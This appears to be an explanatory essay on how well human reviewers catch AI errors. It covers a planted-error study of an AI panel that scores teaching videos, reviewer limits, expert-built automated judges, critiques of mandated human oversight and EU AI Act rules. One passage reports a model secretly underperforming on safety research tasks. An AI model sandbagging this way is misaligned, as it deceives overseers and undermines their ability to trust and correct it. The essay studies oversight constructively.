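In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's reviews of teaching videos. The system, also called EduPanel, uses three AI agents to score videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos without the AI. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been deliberately changed by at least two points.

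| Type of score | Share the raters disagreed with |
|---|---|
| Planted errors, all 26 | 44% |
| Planted errors that were too generous | 51% |
| Planted errors that were too harsh | 40% |
| Planted errors two points off | 29% |
| Planted errors four points off | 55% |
| The AI's correct scores | 10% |

The raters missed even four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, almost half the time. They still told correct scores from incorrect ones better than people did in most earlier experiments. If we count every score they did not disagree with as accepted, their d′ is about 1.1, compared with 0.43 in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

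That figure is probably too high for reviewers of difficult technical work. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could identify from the video without outside knowledge of the subject. They also had one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decide which scores were right.

The raters seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Keeping one's own score is usually the right response to a planted error, and only about one in six of the revisions on those items moved towards the AI's wrong score. But the raters had already scored the items themselves. A specialist who reviews an AI's report without first reaching a conclusion has to correct an error as well as notice it, because otherwise it stays in the report.

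Changing EduPanel's underlying model changed the errors it made. With Google's Gemini, it scored visual qualities 0.67 points too high on average. With a GPT model, that average fell to 0.06 points, although overall agreement with the human raters was about the same. A reviewer who had learned to distrust high visual scores from the Gemini version would have been looking for the wrong errors after the switch.

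Specialists may also disagree about what counts as an error. Krippendorff's α measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The teachers' α was only 0.38 before they saw the AI's ratings. Goldfarb and colleagues gave pairs of specialists explicit standards for grading AI answers about the news, and agreement was much higher. It was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was neutral, and 0.65 on the direction of political bias, just below the researchers' target of 0.67. Clear standards probably helped, though classifying a source may also be easier than judging a lesson.

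The software developers and physicians in earlier trials likewise caught many of an AI's errors and missed others.

### Work beyond the reviewer's ability

Reviewing becomes harder when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer rejects 44% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, as the teachers did. The questions are yes-or-no, and the reviewer reverses each answer they reject.

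| AI's wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 132 | 70 | 762 |
| 100 | 44 | 90 | 854 |
| 20 | 9 | 98 | 891 |

The review raises the weakest AI's correct answers from 700 to 762 but lowers the best AI's from 980 to 891, although the reviewer's skill is the same in both cases. At these rates, overriding the AI helps only if it is wrong more than about 19% of the time.

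The reviewer can still be useful if a rejection leads to an investigation instead of an immediate change. But with the best AI, that means investigating 107 answers to find nine errors, and missing 11 others. A reviewer who spends weeks finding that the AI was nearly always right may stop looking carefully, much like the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms.

Researchers will also find it harder to measure how well reviewers perform. Whoever plants an error must know the right answer, so planted errors mostly test reviewers on work that people can already do. For harder work, researchers can use questions that will be answered later, for example by an experiment, or problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Neither method works for a long piece of scientific reasoning whose conclusion nobody can test soon.

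An advanced AI's errors may also be deliberate. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

Such behaviour weakens the evidence from a track record, which Goldman thought was a lay person's best guide when judging an expert. A record is useful only if the cases people checked resemble the ones they didn't. If the quality of an AI's work depends on the purpose of the task, a good record on ordinary software is weak evidence about its safety research, even when the programming is equally difficult. A reviewer may also be unable to tell whether poor work reflects low effort or a hard problem. Knowing how long the task would take a person helps only a little, because how hard a task is for people is an unreliable guide to whether an AI can do it.

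### Whether to rely on expert review

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that expert judgement is irreplaceable in evaluating AI on subjects like health, defence and politics. In their view, AI companies can't credibly assess their own products, and regulators rarely know each subject well enough to write the criteria. Experts can't read every answer, so Goldfarb and colleagues propose having them write explicit standards and grade a sample, which developers then use to build an automated judge.

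Goldfarb and colleagues tested how well automated judges agree with experts on which sources cited by AI models are poor. A judge given the experts' standards scored 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two AI systems that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. The first judge had an advantage because the experts it was compared with applied the same standards. The researchers acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another panel might have set different standards. Several of them work at Forum AI, which builds such judges.

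Ben Green is much more doubtful about relying on human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are unable to do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway can make things worse, because a government agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who checks its output. If the official misses an error, the agency and the company that sold the tool can also blame the official.

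Suppose a program for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accuses 10% of the people it assesses, and officials catch 44% of those errors. The program will still wrongly accuse 5.6% of people. An agency that would have rejected the program without human review might now adopt it, although the review removes less than half of the harm. Officials with little time may catch fewer errors. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green has since pointed out that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

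Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the tool. This fits much of what Goldfarb and colleagues recommend, since experts could help test a tool before anyone uses it. They disagree mainly about how much protection to expect from people who review decisions one at a time, and the evidence on planted errors supports Green's caution. Such reviewers can still be useful if their false alarms do little harm, because catching 44% of errors is better than catching none.

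Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

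These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in products covered by the EU's sectoral safety laws.

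The evidence better supports the duty to help people understand a system's limitations than the duty to make them aware of automation bias. In the process-control experiments, a warning alone did little to stop students from overlooking faults. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause the bias. A hospital that gives doctors 30 seconds per scan may cause over-reliance however well the seller explains the risk. The paper also identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness.

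*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the question of what standard would show that oversight is effective. One possible standard is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch under normal working conditions. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches more than 80% of such errors, a regulator would need to see the reviewer catch 14 out of 14, since someone who catches exactly 80% would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time. The regulator would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

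### AI specialists and mixed teams

AI specialists who oversee AI are not automatically good judges of a particular tool, even though they know how such systems work and which errors are common. The machine-learning experts who forecast the results of METR's trial did no better than the economists.

AI specialists may also lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. One teaching video in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI identified the error, but all 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it. A computer scientist without biological training would probably have missed it too. Adding more reviewers who lacked the same knowledge would not have helped.

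In an invented example, an AI's reports contain 100 errors. Fifty are biology mistakes, and the other 50 are errors typical of AI, such as invented references or reports of tests the AI never ran. A biologist catches 60% of the biology errors and 20% of the AI errors, while an AI specialist catches 10% and 60%. When two people review the same report, each person's chance of catching an error is independent of the other's.

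| Reviewers | Biology errors caught | AI errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI specialist | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| One biologist | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Two biologists | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| One biologist and one AI specialist | 32 | 34 | 66 |

The mixed pair catches only six more errors than the two biologists. But assuming independence overstates how many errors the biologists would catch, because they have similar training and will tend to miss the same things. If the second biologist missed everything the first one did, the pair would catch 40 errors instead of 60. The mixed pair should have fewer misses in common. Any second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct items, two independent reviewers will together reject up to 19%.

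Article 14 already requires a second reviewer in one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require the reviewers to have different kinds of expertise.

Mixed teams may be more useful for testing a tool than for reviewing its answers one by one. A hospital could test a program locally by having radiologists establish the right answers and AI specialists look for patterns in the program's errors. Dong and colleagues, who are AI researchers, compared EduPanel's scores with a reference based partly on the teachers' ratings and found that EduPanel's scores for visual qualities were too high. Combining experts' partial knowledge in this way can reveal weaknesses in a tool that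 none of them knew about alone, and reviewers can then spend their limited time on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Researchers could test the value of mixed teams by planting subject errors and typical AI errors in the same reports. They would give the reports to pairs of domain experts, pairs of AI specialists and mixed pairs, allow equal time, and compare how many errors each type of pair caught and how much correct work it rejected.
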